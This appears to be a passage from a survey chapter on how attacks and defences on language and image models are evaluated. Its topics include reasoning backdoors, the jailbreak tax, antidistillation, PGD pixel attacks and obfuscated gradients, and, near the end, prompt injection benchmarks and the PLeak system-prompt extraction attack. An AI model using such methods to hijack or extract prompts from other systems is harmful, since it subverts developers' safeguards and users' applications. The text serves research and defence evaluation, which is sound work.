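Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to attack. GPT-4 was the most accurate and the most vulnerable, with an average ASR of 97.0% over the six datasets. But on GSM8K, PaLM 2 solved fewer problems than GPT-3.5 and was easier to attack, and four models are a small sample from which to infer a trend. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors that target reasoning, claims only that better reasoning may increase exposure.

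The attack's success also depended on the trigger's position. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, moving the trigger from the end of the question to the beginning reduced the ASR from 97.0% to 10.0%, and moving it to the middle reduced it to 6.0%.

One defence, shuffling the steps within each example, lowered the backdoor's ASR on GPT-4 to 37.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean prompts from 91.2% to 83.6%. A second defence, shuffling all the words in the steps, lowered the ASR to 0.4%, but accuracy fell to 53.5%.

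The attacker must be able to edit the user's prompt, as a dishonest prompt-writing service could. Someone with that access could often do damage more simply, though a backdoor stays hidden until the trigger appears. Current models also reason step by step without being shown examples, so these results from 2023-era models can't be used to estimate the risk to a typical user now.

### How much accuracy a jailbreak costs

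A successful jailbreak can still produce a useless answer. Judging whether instructions for a weapon would work takes expertise. Researchers also need to know how well the model would have answered without safety training, and developers rarely provide a version without it.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. They took a model that could do school arithmetic, made it refuse to do any, jailbroke it and checked its answers. The original model supplied the missing baseline. They defined the tax as the share of its accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

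jailbroken accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions the jailbroken model answers

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

They used 1,000 GSM8K problems and made models refuse them in three ways. The first was a system prompt, a standing instruction that the jailbreaks could not edit, which made Llama 3.1 70B refuse 99.6% of the problems. The second was fine-tuning on examples of refusals, which made the same model refuse 95.5%. For the third, called EvilMath, they reworded problems to mention subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking without changing the arithmetic, so that a model's existing safety training would make it refuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems.

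The tax varied widely among the eight types of jailbreak. In PAIR, a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt until the target complies. Against Llama 3.1 70B with the system prompt, PAIR had a tax of up to 91%, even though the team told the rewriting model to change only the context around each question. The original model solved 93.9% of the problems, so a 91% tax leaves an accuracy of about 8%.

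The refusals themselves don't explain the loss. Accuracy was unaffected when an added instruction cancelled the original one, and it stayed close to normal with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance. A jailbreak's success rate was also a poor predictor of how much it reduced accuracy. On EvilMath, PAIR and a related method got answers from Claude more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

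Using arithmetic in place of harmful tasks assumes that a jailbreak reduces performance on both to a similar degree. One mistake makes the answer to a word problem wrong, but it may or may not make a long set of instructions fail. Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, which is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to arithmetic, though recognising the right option is easier than writing a workable plan. The loss was no greater on harder mathematics. Under PAIR, Llama 3.1 70B lost over 80% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems and even more on GSM8K.

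The method also depends on artificial refusals resembling real ones. EvilMath is the best test of this, but the rewording itself can lower accuracy. To check whether a strange setting alone confused the model, the team reworded the problems again with harmless subjects such as unicorns. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original GSM8K problems but only 52.0% of the unicorn versions. The team therefore kept an EvilMath problem only if the target model had solved its unicorn version. This removes most of the problems damaged by rewording but favours those the model solved once by luck, so the measured tax may be slightly too high.

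The formula is also weak when a jailbreak often fails, because it compares accuracy on the questions the jailbroken model answered with accuracy on the whole set. A jailbreak that worked mainly on easy problems would seem to lower accuracy only slightly. Comparing both models on only the answered questions would remove this mismatch.

### Protecting a model's reasoning from being copied

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its step-by-step solutions and training another model on them. This is called distillation. The original model is the teacher, and the model trained on its solutions is the student. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani and colleagues (2025) tried to make the teacher's solutions bad training material while keeping them useful to ordinary customers.

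Antidistillation sampling adjusts the teacher's score for each possible next token using a proxy student, a smaller model that stands in for the unknown copier:

adjusted score = teacher's score + λ × estimated harm to the proxy student from training on the token

The teacher then picks its next token using the adjusted scores. Setting λ = 0 turns the defence off, while a larger λ harms the student more but also pushes the teacher further from its normal output.

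*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats this kind of defence as a generalisation of data poisoning. Here the model's owner produces the harmful training examples, and the copier is the victim. The owner doesn't know which student model the copier will use, so a fair test needs a student different from the proxy.

GSM8K can measure how a defence against distillation affects both teacher and student, since the same program can grade the teacher with the defence on and the student after training on the teacher's solutions. Savani and colleagues report that their method makes the solutions much less useful for distillation while preserving the teacher's performance. Defences should be compared by how much they lower the student's score for a given drop in the teacher's score, because any owner could ruin a student by making the teacher write nonsense.

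A solution can contain nonsense and still reach the correct final answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows GSM8K solutions in which the defence introduced meaningless fragments or switched languages partway through, sometimes without changing the answer. Such a solution would be much less useful to a customer who wants to follow the working, yet the teacher's accuracy would be unchanged. A copier could also notice and discard the odd passages, so *Hiding in Plain Sight* includes detectability in its design.

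*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a more serious objection, concluding that reinforcement learning easily defeats defences against distillation. In its experiment, the copier first trains the student on the protected solutions and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the student practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The experiment used a student with 0.5 billion parameters, a teacher with 1.5 billion and three strengths of antidistillation sampling (λ = 0.0316, 0.05 and 0.18).

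Any test of antidistillation should include this adaptive attack, which also shows a limit of testing on arithmetic. The program that grades GSM8K answers can also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, so the copier needs the teacher less than it would for tasks with no automatic check. The defence might last longer on tasks where good answers are harder to recognise, but testing that would require a different dataset.

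### Wrong labels, memorised problems and changed numbers

The contractors who wrote GSM8K re-solved one another's problems, and Cobbe and colleagues repaired or discarded any that caused disagreement. In a second check on a smaller sample, people still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. That figure turned out to underestimate the faults in the test set.

In 2025, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues released GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of GSM8K. They inspected the 219 test problems on which at least one of several leading models gave an answer different from the official one. They removed 110 for ambiguity or other faults and corrected the answers to 10, so they removed or corrected about 9% of the 1,319 test problems. They would have missed any wrong official answer that every model also gave.

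The corrections greatly changed the comparison between good models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B each made 45 errors on the original test, but on the corrected one Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. Faulty labels can hide the effect of an attack in the same way. An attack that caused Claude to make 15 more errors would raise its total by a third on the original test, from 45 to 60, but to more than eight times as high on the corrected one, from 2 to 17.

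Models may have memorised GSM8K's test problems and answers during training, because the dataset has been public since 2021. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by commissioning GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems of similar style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models showed little difference, so memorisation can explain only a small part of their high GSM8K scores. Memorisation could still distort a test of an attack on a weaker model, because rewording a memorised problem may stop the model from recalling the answer without affecting its ability to reason.

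*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Models' accuracy usually fell when the numbers changed, and changing only the names had less effect. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy differed by more than 12 percentage points between its best and worst sets of 100 problems. Chance could explain much of that gap because the sets are so small, so the drop in average accuracy is better evidence of a real weakness. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

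A researcher who changes the wording of a problem should test harmless changes of the same size as a control. Otherwise, a drop of a few points might come from the new numbers or names rather than the attack.

Leading models now solve almost every valid GSM8K problem. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a fine-tuned model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to reach 80%. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, about eight million times fewer, and a second model that chose among its solutions. The model that wrote the solutions had trained on a large set of similar problems written by GPT-3.5, so the result is better evidence of skill at school arithmetic than of general reasoning.

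Once a model scores near-perfectly on a benchmark, the benchmark can no longer show improvement at arithmetic, but it is convenient for testing attacks. The model already answers almost every problem correctly, so researchers can use almost all of them and, after controlling for chance, attribute most new errors to the attack. They can also measure rare failures if there are enough problems and the labels are correct. But a model's resistance on easy problems is weak evidence of its resistance on harder ones, where it has less margin for error.

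### How many questions a test needs

With AQuA's 254 test questions, sampling error alone can hide a moderate attack. For accuracy p on n questions, an approximate 95% interval extends this far either side of the measured value:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At 80% accuracy on AQuA's 254 test questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 254), or about 4.9 percentage points, so the confidence interval runs from roughly 75% to 85%. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the same accuracy would have a margin of about 2.2 points.

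Suppose a model answers 203 of the 254 AQuA questions correctly before an attack and 188 afterwards, a drop of 5.9 points. If the two results came from different sets of questions, the margin for the difference would be 7.3 points, so the attack might have had no effect. But the model answered the same questions both times, and the researcher can count how many answers changed:

| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack |
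|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 183 | 20 |
| Wrong before the attack | 5 | 46 |

Only the 20 questions that the model newly got wrong and the 5 it newly got right contribute to the difference. Calling these counts b and c:

margin for the difference = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

This gives a margin of 3.8 points, about half the earlier one. The estimated drop now lies between 2.1 and 9.7 points, which is good evidence that accuracy fell.

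Pairing narrows the margin of error here because most answers did not switch between right and wrong. If 90 answers had switched instead of 25, with the same overall drop, the margin would be about as wide as with separate sets of questions. Models that sample their answers can produce many such switches without any attack. Running the original questions twice shows how many to expect.

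## MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacks that change pixels

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are sets of small images, which a text-only model can't process. They appear in writing about language-model security because researchers used them to develop adversarial training and many other defences, along with the usual ways of testing whether a defence works. Many of those tests were too weak, and the mistakes are easier to see with images than with text because each image has one correct label and a researcher can measure exactly how much an attacker has changed it.

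### What the pictures show

Yann LeCun and colleagues made MNIST in the 1990s from handwriting that a government agency had collected from US census workers and school pupils. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 28 pixels square and shows one light digit on a dark background. Classifying the digits is easy. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small network for only two passes through the data, and it classified 98.63% of the test images correctly.

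CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky released in 2009, has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs, ships and trucks. The photographs are in colour but only 32 pixels square, so a cat can be hard to tell from a dog. The best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of the photographs correctly, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of defended and undefended models.

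### Projected gradient descent, step by step

To a classifier, an image is a list of brightness values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. In a bounded attack, the attacker may change all of these values, but none by more than a fixed amount ε, called the budget. The attacker looks for the permitted change δ that raises the model's loss the most:

strongest attack = the δ that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y), where |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

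Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The loss L is high when the model assigns a low probability to the correct label.

The usual budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.031, on CIFAR-10. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced both, or at least made them standard. The change is very hard to see on CIFAR-10 but plainly visible on MNIST as grey smudges, though people can still read the digit.

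Nobody can check every permitted image, so attackers search. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each:

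x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α × sign of the gradient of L at x_t)

The step size is α. The projection Π moves any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.

The table shows one update of an attack on an invented three-pixel image, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1. The attack has already made a few changes before this update.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
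| Before this update | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Gradient of the loss | 2.00 | −0.30 | 0.01 |
| After the step | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Permitted range | 0.00 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| After the projection | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

PGD moves all three pixels by 0.1 because it uses only the sign of the gradient, even though the first pixel's gradient is 200 times as large as the third's. The first pixel then exceeds its budget, so PGD moves it back to 0.40. The second needs no correction. The third is within its budget but brighter than white, so PGD lowers it to 1.00.

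Mądry and colleagues started each PGD attack from a random point within the budget. On MNIST they took up to 100 steps of 0.01 and tried 20 starting points per image. On CIFAR-10 they took up to 20 steps of 2/255. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on a handful of images and found that the final loss hardly varied. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

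They used the same attack for adversarial training, replacing each training image with the attacked version that PGD finds. The table shows how one large network did on CIFAR-10 after three kinds of training.

| Training images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Attacked with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
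| Attacked with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second network got every image wrong under PGD, but testing it with FGSM alone would have made it seem almost invulnerable. It did better on images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones, because FGSM makes such a narrow range of changes that the network had learned to recognise them. On MNIST, the network trained on PGD examples kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack.

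These accuracy figures are upper limits, because an attack can miss a harmful change that a longer search might find. On MNIST, the measured accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one starting point, and fell to 89.3% with more steps and starting points.

### Defences that blocked the gradient

A defence can stop PGD without making the model harder to fool. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Images that fool the classifier still exist, but PGD can't find them. The overconfident film-review classifiers that Raina and colleagues studied blocked TextFooler in much the same way.

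*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences presented at a single conference. Their designers had claimed they withstood white-box attacks, but seven relied on useless or misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the budgets the designers had set. The table compares the accuracy under attack that the original papers reported with the accuracy that remained after an attack designed for the defence. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

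| Defence | Dataset | First reported | Under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, which has the same effect on gradients as rounding. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence to get the classifier's output, but computed the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the encoding. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to guide the search. They used the same method against PixelDefend, which passes each image through a second model meant to clean it.

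Random resizing needed a different approach because the defence changes the image at random each time, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attack averages the gradient over many random versions of the image. The defence's designers had considered an attack that covered many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible.

Two of the nine defences held up, both forms of adversarial training. Adding thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective, as Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy without it in the same tests. This is probably because the combined model had trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one.

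Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of a faulty test that researchers can check for without inventing a new attack. Something is wrong if a one-step attack works better than a many-step one, or if an attacker who can't see the model does better than one who can. An attack that may change pixels by any amount should always succeed, because it can replace the picture altogether. The thermometer paper's own results showed the second of these signs. Images made to fool a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack, which uses full access to the model, left it at 80%.

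They also define an adaptive attack strictly, as one the attacker designs after the defence is final. If the defence's designers then change it, they need to test it against a new attack, because they had already seen the old one when they made the change.

### RobustBench and the best result on CIFAR-10

After several rounds of defences being published and then broken, it was hard to tell which ones worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with a public ranking that tests every model in the same way. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one uses no gradients, so a defence can't stop it by hiding its gradients. None of the four needs tuning, which removes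 an easy way to weaken the test by accident.

A fixed test can still fail against an unusual defence. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly and models that run their own search before answering. They admit this may bias the ranking. They invite other researchers to attack the listed models, and the ranking shows the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained for each model.

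| Year | Best CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy without attack | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2021 | Top of the ranking | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2024 | Top of the ranking | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2017 figure comes from PGD alone, so the real improvement since then is probably a little larger. Progress on the ranking stopped after the 2024 model, which was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. All 98 models that Bunzel took from this part of the ranking date from 2024 or earlier. Perhaps nobody has found a better method, or people have lost interest in submitting one. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and a budget of 8/255.

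The MeanSparse entry modifies the top model by suppressing small variations in its internal values, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that used Athalye and colleagues' method to work around the new component reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified model. Defences failed in a similar way, on a larger scale, in 2018. Bunzel's July 2026 comparison still calls MeanSparse the most robust model and cites the 75.28% figure.

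Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the 2024 model, also measured how robustness grows with the size of the model and the amount of training data, and predicted that it would level off at about 90%. They then showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer matched their original labels. In a blurry 32-by-32-pixel image of a cat, a change of 8/255 is sometimes enough that people no longer see a cat.

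So attacks can change the true label on CIFAR-10, as they can with film reviews, even though the budget was supposed to prevent this. A model that scored 100% would be giving the original label to pictures that people now see differently. Such pictures account for roughly the last 10 points. The 16 points between the best model's score and 90% are real failures.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

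Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on defences rarely report how well an undefended model would have done. On average, the 98 defended models classified 87.49% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, 12 points below the best ordinary classifier. Much of that gap comes from the ordinary classifier's better design. The defended models scored 7.6 points lower than undefended models of the same or a similar design.

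Whether the loss is worth it depends on how often someone attacks. If attackers send a share a of the images:

overall accuracy = (1 − a) × accuracy without attack + a × accuracy under attack

The top defended model correctly classifies 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked ones. Compared with an ordinary model that gets 99.5% of clean images right and every attacked image wrong, it makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7% of images are attacked. A photo-sorting service would see a smaller share of attacks than that, so it would do better without the defence. A filter that blocks banned images might need the defence, if attackers actually limit themselves to tiny changes.

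### Whether real attackers keep their changes small

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and his co-authors looked for a real product or system whose attacker would have to make changes that people can't notice, and found none. People who illegally stream a boxing match do try to fool the software that looks for copies, but they crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Papers often use the example of a stop sign altered subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead.

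They also describe an attack in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. The top defended model on CIFAR-10 misclassifies about one unaltered image in 16, compared with one in 200 for the best ordinary classifier, so the defence makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagreed. He argued that security also depends on how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it, and a gradient attack on an undefended model works almost every time.

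In the opinion piece *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) objects to measuring attacks by the size of their pixel changes. Moving an image one pixel to the left looks like no change to a person, but it can alter many brightness values by far more than 8/255. When companies classify images automatically at scale, usually nobody looks at the images, so an attacker doesn't need to hide the changes from people.

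MNIST also has its own weakness as a benchmark, because almost all of its pixels are close to black or white. An attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to no less than 0.7, so turning every pixel below 0.5 black and every pixel above it white undoes most of the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that their robust MNIST network had learned something similar. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of the three removed the pixels below a certain brightness.

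This can't be the whole explanation, because a network with the same features built in by hand failed against PGD on every test image. But the cut-off depends on pictures being nearly black and white. CIFAR-10's photographs use the whole range of brightness, so no cut-off would restore them. The same training method kept only 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with an attack budget about a tenth as large.

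Gilmer and his co-authors tested the robust MNIST network without the budget on pixel changes. They changed only background pixels at some distance from the digit, by any amount, and accuracy fell to 0% although people could still read the digits. A second attack, which required no knowledge of the model, drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. The network misclassified half of the images within six attempts. Its 89.3% therefore applies to only one narrow kind of change.

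Researchers and teachers still use MNIST because an experiment takes minutes. In a paper presented in March 2026, Hummel and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD on it for teaching, and they list its simplicity as a limitation. PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.15 lowered their classifier's accuracy to 32.47%, and reducing the attacked images to 16 brightness levels raised accuracy to 46.56%. They had made those images to attack the undefended classifier, so the test was non-adaptive. Athalye and colleagues had already broken this type of defence on ImageNet. Hummel and colleagues present the defence only as an illustration and warn against relying on it.

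### Privacy defences tested on the same pictures

Researchers also use CIFAR-10 to test defences against membership inference. It suits this purpose because they can train many small models on random halves of the dataset and know exactly which images each model has seen. But revealing that a particular image, such as a photograph of a frog, was in the training data would harm nobody.

A common way to train an accurate model with differential privacy is to start from one already trained on public web images, then train it further on the private data while adding noise. In 2022, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini questioned whether the usual benchmarks show how well this would work on sensitive data. The web has many pictures of cats and trucks, so a model may need to learn very little from the "private" part of the test, but medical scans have far fewer public equivalents.

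In 2024, Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Tramèr criticised how researchers measure the defences. Most papers report how well an attack does on average, but an unusual record, such as a mislabelled picture, is much easier to detect than a typical one. Suppose a training set has 1,000 members, 10 of them unusual. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack flags 9 of the unusual members and 10 of the other 990. Its overall true-positive rate is 1.9%, close to the 1% expected from guessing, even though it detects 90% of the unusual members, who are most at risk.

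Aerni and colleagues re-examined five privacy defences with no mathematical guarantee, using stronger attacks and measuring the leak for the most exposed items. The original evaluations had underestimated the leak by about a factor of ten. All five defences did worse than ordinary differentially private training with the noise set low enough to keep the model accurate, even though so little noise gives no meaningful theoretical guarantee. This comparison needs few resources, and a paper that proposes a new privacy defence for a language model should include it too.

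### What carries over to language models

Defences for language models need to be tested with adaptive attacks, much as image defences do. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, much like what happened with image defences in 2018.

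A limit on pixel changes applies to a language model only if the model accepts images. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that small changes to an image could make such models produce harmful text, at a time when automatic attacks through text alone often failed. Text has no equivalent of raising a pixel by 0.01, so the attacker has to swap whole words or characters, and the gradient is a much poorer guide to which swap will work. Word-substitution attacks instead require the new text to stay similar to the original, but someone writing a jailbreak has no original text to stay close to and no reason to keep the prompt short.

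Hummel and colleagues also tested a spam classifier. They altered the spelling and spacing of spam messages, and the classifier still caught every example they show. They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of data. But their image attack followed the gradient, while their text changes came from a short list fixed in advance, so the comparison does not establish that text models are harder to fool. Pixel changes chosen without the gradient might also have had little effect.

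In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Javier Rando and colleagues argue that the problems researchers now study in language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the earlier problem of small pixel changes in images. A decade of work did not solve that earlier problem, even though it has an exact definition and a program can compute the score. On CIFAR-10, an attack on a picture of a ship succeeds if the model calls it anything else, but judges can disagree about whether a jailbreak worked.

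## Ordinary text tasks reused to test prompt injection and prompt leakage

Labelled datasets supply thousands of instructions with known right answers, and injecting one of these lets a researcher avoid disputes over whether a prompt injection attack worked. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, built such a test from seven ordinary language tasks. In each trial, the user asks for one task and the attacker injects another.

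### Two tasks in one input

In the benchmark paper's example of a real attack, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV that an employer will screen with a language model. The applicant controls the CV but not the employer's instruction, and doesn't know which model will read it. The benchmark keeps this threat model but replaces the CV with text from a dataset.

Each task consists of an instruction, such as a request to say whether a message is spam, and data, such as the message itself. A test item joins two tasks:

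input = user's instruction + user's data + injected instruction + injected data

The attacker supplies the last two parts, which reach the model as if they belonged to the user's data. Liu and colleagues compared five ways of joining the tasks, from placing one after the other to a "combined attack" that uses several tricks to make the model switch to the attacker's task. They used seven tasks in each role, which gave 49 pairings. For each task, they drew 100 examples for the user's role and 100 different ones for the attacker's, then scored 100 random combinations per pairing.

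Sentiment analysis uses SST-2. Spam detection uses SMS Spam, a 2011 collection of 5,574 text messages, 747 of them spam. A model that never answered "spam" would label about 87% of the messages correctly. Summarisation uses Gigaword, which pairs the opening sentence of a news article with its headline. The headline serves as the correct summary.

Suppose an application checks text messages for spam and receives an invented message, "Running ten minutes late, see you at the station", with the label "not spam". The attacker has added a request for the sentiment of an invented review sentence, "A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast", whose label is "positive". The reply shows which task the model did:

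| Reply | What the model did |
|---|---|
| "not spam" | The user's task |
| "positive" | The injected task, correctly |
| "negative" | The injected task, incorrectly |

A short program can tell which task the model performed because the two tasks have different answers. When both tasks are spam detection, "not spam" could refer to either message, so Liu and colleagues use only spam as the user's data and only innocent messages as the injected data. "Not spam" is then the attacker's answer. However, a model that ignores the injection but mistakes the spam for an innocent message is still wrongly counted as hijacked.

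They use two main measures:

attack success value = total score of the replies against the injected task's correct answers ÷ number of combinations

matching rate = total score of the replies against the model's own answers to the injected task alone ÷ number of combinations

A classification reply scores 1 or 0. A summary's score depends on how many words it shares with the headline, and grammar correction uses a similar overlap score. The attack success value falls when a model follows the injected instruction but gets the answer wrong, so it is not quite an attack success rate (ASR). The matching rate is meant to correct for this.

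### Results from 2023 and later tests

The table shows the combined attack on GPT-4 when the user's task is spam detection.

| Injected task | Score when asked directly | Attack success value | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis (SST-2) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Spam detection (SMS Spam) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Natural language inference (RTE) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Hate-speech detection (HSOL) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
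| Duplicate-sentence detection (MRPC) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Grammar correction (Jfleg) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Summarisation (Gigaword) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

When the intended task was spam detection, attacks made GPT-4 give the correct sentiment for 94% of inputs, as often as when it was asked for the sentiment directly. In every row, the scores with and without an attack are nearly the same. For summarisation, GPT-4 scored no higher than 0.41 even without an attack, and a good summary can share few words with the headline, so the score doesn't mean that 41% of the attacks worked.

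The matching rate can also be misleading. With spam detection as both the user's task and the injected task, Llama-2-13b-chat had an attack success value of 0.04 but a matching rate of 0.58. In most of the matches, the model must have answered "spam" and would also have given that wrong answer about the injected message alone. But "spam" was the right answer to the user's message, so the model may have ignored the injection.

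The combined attack had an average success value of 0.62 and a matching rate of 0.78 across ten models and all 49 pairings. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable (the correlation with size was 0.63), which Liu and colleagues suspect is because they follow instructions better. That is plausible, but ten models is a small sample, and the sizes of some commercial ones are estimates. The way the team queried GPT-4 favoured the attacker. They put the user's instruction in the system prompt and the untrusted data in the user message, where a chat model expects requests, so a model that obeyed an instruction there was doing roughly what its developers intended.

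None of the ten defences was sufficient. Paraphrasing the data before the model reads it lowered GPT-4's average attack success value from 0.75 to 0.21. It also lowered the grammar correction score when there was no attack from 0.48 to 0.01, presumably because a paraphrase removes the errors the model is supposed to correct.

The choice of datasets also affected the detectors' results. One detector used GPT-4 to judge whether a text was safe to pass on. It caught every combined attack, but it also flagged 93% of the clean texts from the hate-speech set and 83% of those from SMS Spam. Liu and colleagues attribute these false positives to an overcautious model. Another likely reason is that these datasets contain abuse and fraud, which a cautious model might flag even without an injection.

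A second detector checked whether the reply was a valid answer to the user's task. When that task was spam detection, the detector missed only 17% of attacks, because a reply such as "positive" is not a verdict on spam. Most of the misses probably came from the one injected task, out of seven, that was also spam detection. A real spammer would want the answer "not spam", which this detector accepts. The average over the seven injected tasks therefore makes the defence look much better than it would be against a spammer, who is the most likely attacker.

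These results describe models from 2023, but researchers still use the design. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2025) tests a defence by pairing five of the same seven types of task. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) varied the user's and attacker's prompts more widely and added adaptive attacks. They found existing defences less successful than earlier papers had reported. They also argue that a test should check whether a defence harms the model's general abilities, because a score on the user's task alone may not show that harm.

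### Prompt leakage from mock applications

To test prompt leakage, researchers need many hidden prompts whose exact wording they know, so they can check what the attacker recovers. In *PLeak*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) created mock applications from five datasets, including Rotten Tomatoes and one called Financial, which is probably the Financial PhraseBank, a set of about 4,800 sentences from financial news labelled as positive, negative or neutral. For these two datasets, the system prompt consists of an instruction and a few examples from the dataset, about 50 to 60 tokens in all.

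The secret is this prompt, and the dataset only provides a task for the application. The score does not depend on whether the application classifies sentences correctly, or at all. The labels, which made scoring easy for Liu and colleagues, affect the score here only as part of the text to steal.

The attacker in PLeak can query the application but can't see its model. The attack starts on a separate model with 16 practice prompts. A search algorithm looks for a short query that makes this model repeat the beginning of each practice prompt, then gradually extends the text to be repeated until it covers the whole prompt. The attacker sends several such queries to the real application and keeps the longest text that two replies have in common. The recovered text counts as an exact match if it is identical to the hidden prompt, apart from punctuation.

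On Rotten Tomatoes, PLeak recovered the exact prompt from all the mock applications that used GPT-J, 75.5% of those that used Llama 2 and 69.6% of those that used Vicuna. The best of four earlier or adapted attacks recovered 8.7%, 10.1% and 52.6% respectively. All three models are small and open, and date from 2023 or earlier.

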